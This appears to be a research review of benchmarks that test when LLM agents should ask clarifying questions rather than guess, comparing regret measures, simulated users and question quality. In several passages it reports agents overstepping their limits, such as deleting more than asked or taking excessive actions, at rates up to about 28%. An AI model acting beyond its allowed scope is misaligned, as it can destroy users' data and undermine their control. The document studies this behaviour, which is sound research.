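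In one task, the agent schedules door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.35. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without it, so this second fact has zero regret. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. It sounds as important as the fact it resembles, so it is a good test of whether the agent asks about what matters.

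The regret of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent knows all the other missing facts, the regret of vehicle 1's deadline falls from 0.35 to 0.007, and the regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.14.

A fact can also affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, a higher glucose syrup price cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the most profitable blend stays the same. The regret is zero because the company would lose that money whether or not the agent asked.

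Regret, unlike the value of information, ignores probability. Suppose the usual plan is perfect unless some fact is true, in which case it is impossible. A safer plan always works but is 20% worse than the usual one if the fact is false. The regret is 0.2 however likely the fact is, but an answer would save 0.1 on average if the fact has a 50% chance of being true and only 0.01 if the chance is 1%. An agent could therefore be right not to ask about a fact with high regret if it has good reason to think the fact unlikely.

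The researchers tested four models: GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. When the agents received every fact at the start, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, that share rose to 58% to 98%. So the main difficulty was getting the facts, although some models also struggled to solve the largest problems.

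GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questions were only slightly better than random ones at finding the facts that mattered. In the main group of large tasks, that advantage disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task in that group and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

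If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. Three of the models had average losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on their first plans and between 0.42 and 0.45 on their last. GLM-5.3 Flash cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking fewer than one question per task. Tang and colleagues judge asking by the first plan because later plans also reflect what the agent learned from being rejected. They limit how many messages the operator can send but don't deduct anything for each question, so the score doesn't measure whether the questions were worth the operator's time. The project is still in progress, and the results come from a single run of each task.

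Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, used trial runs instead of a solver to find out which missing details matter. They removed details from the instructions for office work, code repair and tool use, and then had agents attempt the tasks several times. They sorted the resulting 285 tasks into three groups:

- **Outcome-critical** (121 tasks): every attempt failed.
- **Divergent** (94 tasks): some attempts succeeded and the results varied.
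- **Benign** (70 tasks): the agents reliably worked out the missing detail.

The benign tasks are useful controls because their instructions look incomplete but a question would add little. The labels depend on the agents that made the attempts, though, and a more capable agent might work out details that these couldn't. Luck can also affect the labels, since an agent guessing between two equally likely readings has a one-in-eight chance of being right three times in a row.

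The researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user to make asking a question seem more or less undesirable. The table shows the results of 300 attempts at tool-use tasks. The gain is the increase in the average score for partly completed work, compared with agents that couldn't ask.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 |
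| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked less when it thought the user was busy. Pu and colleagues report the average gain per question, but a designer deciding how often an agent should ask needs to know how much additional questions help. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, but going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3, which might not justify interrupting the user 80 more times.

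Two models can also gain equally from asking different numbers of questions. On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't assign a value to the user's time, so their results don't show how much of a drawback the extra questions are.

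Their success rates can overstate how reliable an agent is, because a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between two backup folders would pass about 88% of the time by this measure. It would choose correctly only 50% of the time on a single attempt, which is all a user gets if their only copy is in one of those folders.

### Prompts that give the answer away

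An agent can tell from a benchmark's prompts when to be careful. Qu and colleagues studied agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains, among the rubbish, a file called `.env.old` with the only copy of some passwords. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch.

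When the limits were stated, the coding agent Claude Code never overstepped them when running on the model GLM-4.6. Without the statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. A benchmark that always states the limits therefore tests whether an agent can follow a list, but real users usually leave the agent to work out the limits itself. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when Qu and colleagues also varied the scenarios in four other ways.

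In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a hint about ambiguity. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer. They contain 463 ambiguities, such as a description that fits several people or a ranking with no stated criterion. Under a neutral prompt, the agent had to notice these by itself. A guided prompt included a warning that a question might be ambiguous and an instruction to ask when necessary.

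The researchers scored detection with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the ambiguities and rarely asks without reason. Averaged over ten models, the guided prompt raised F1 from 45% to 65%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. For Claude Opus 4.7, F1 rose from 49% to 69%, while the share of correct answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. The neutral prompt is the better indicator of how an agent will behave with ordinary users, because the guided prompt measures what the agent can do when someone reminds it.

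The software that runs the model can matter even more than the prompt. In Qu and colleagues' main test of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more of their tasks, so the lower rate was not due to doing less work, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. *SNARE* (2026) tested 20 combinations of agent and model and found overstepping in about 20% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios were designed to provoke overstepping, so that figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice.

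### Simulated users

Ask2Decide, LHAW and DiscoBench use a language model to play the user, because having people answer the agent in every run would be too expensive. Tang and colleagues checked how realistic this is by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator.

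The simulated operator made the agent look worse at asking questions and slightly better at recovering from bad first plans. With the simulated operator, 48.5% of the agent's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 32.9% when people answered the same agent. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% with the simulated operator and 7.6% with people.

Tang and colleagues then built another simulated operator that copies how often people reject a plan, give a hint or state the correcting fact. It leaves out that fact 48% of the time, which is much closer to the human rate. The human sessions were somewhat artificial too, because participants had written notes of the facts and a tool that pointed to the relevant one, whereas a real dispatcher might forget or misremember a fact.

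Other simulated users also make asking look unusually rewarding. In DiscoBench, one clue from the user is enough to resolve each ambiguity, and the simulated user always has it. Agents that searched and then asked got past 93% of the ambiguous steps, compared with 57% for agents that guessed straight away. Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed did worst, at 52%.

Tao and colleagues conclude that agents often find several candidates and then keep searching when they should ask. That is plausible, but the agents chose when to keep searching, possibly on the harder steps. A fairer comparison would randomly assign agents to ask or to keep searching. The designer could also have the simulated user sometimes reply late, wrongly or with "I don't know", since each lowers the value of asking.

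### Whether the question was any good

An agent can pause at the right moment but ask an unhelpful question. If there are two old backups, asking "May I delete the old backup?" doesn't settle which one to delete, but a test that only counts pauses would still give the agent full credit. DiscoBench avoids this by scoring separately whether the agent noticed an ambiguity and whether its question helped.

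| Model, neutral prompt | Questions per task | Questions that led to progress | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 89.5% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 60.7% | 16.1% |

Qwen's questions were excellent but rare. MiniMax's were almost nine times as frequent, but many achieved nothing. Ranking the models by the number of questions would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by quality, although both models got most of the answers wrong.

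Pu and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' questions for faults. It found at least one in 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, and in 45% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault was asking several things at once. This might be less serious than it sounds, because a user may prefer one message with two questions to two interruptions.

The designer can measure a question's usefulness by running the rest of the task twice, once with the user's real reply and once with a reply that contains no useful information. If the results are the same, the agent gained nothing from asking. ProactiveBench includes a similar check, in which irrelevant requests replace the useful ones. The designer should also record when the agent asks each question, because Gulati and colleagues found that an answer can lose most of its value partway through a task.

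### Whether any benchmark varies the gap

Ji and colleagues come closest to varying the gap and the stakes separately. They wrote each of 69 server-maintenance tasks in 32 ways, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of potential harm. Each task's files, tools and correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions, so any consistent difference in behaviour came from the wording.

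Agents acted slightly less often when the request identified the target by a vague phrase such as "the old one" than when it gave a full name (60% of runs versus 71%), but the share of those actions that were correct and did nothing extra fell from 68% to 9%. Raising the potential harm barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of low-harm runs to 64.0% of high-harm runs. This is a serious failing if asking is equally burdensome in both cases, because the same doubt justifies more questions when a mistake would do more damage. However, the test had only two levels of harm, and the agents learned about the harm only from the wording of the request.

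Some agents asked much more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 2%. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest share of runs with a fully correct result, 37%, but also with a wrong or excessive action, 46%. Either figure alone would be misleading, so errors need to be plotted against tasks attempted. Ji and colleagues' main error rate, 56% to 68%, covers only the runs in which an agent acted. As a share of all runs, it was 27% to 46%.

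A vaguer target presumably brings the agent's options closer together, but Ji and colleagues didn't set the probability of each candidate or the value of each outcome, so nobody can calculate how close they are. AgentAbstain, LHAW, DiscoBench and Qu and colleagues' scenarios don't set these numbers either. Ask2Decide has exact values for plans, but it varies what a missing fact could change, not how close the agent's two best plans are.

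None of these benchmarks varies the gap while holding the stakes and the available information fixed. Experiments on people do this more directly, for example by offering an 80% chance of a reward against a 70% chance. An equivalent test for language-model agents could use tasks like the five backup choices above, with known probabilities and scores. Without such a test, it is unclear whether these agents spend the most effort on the choices that matter least, as Fredkin's paradox describes.
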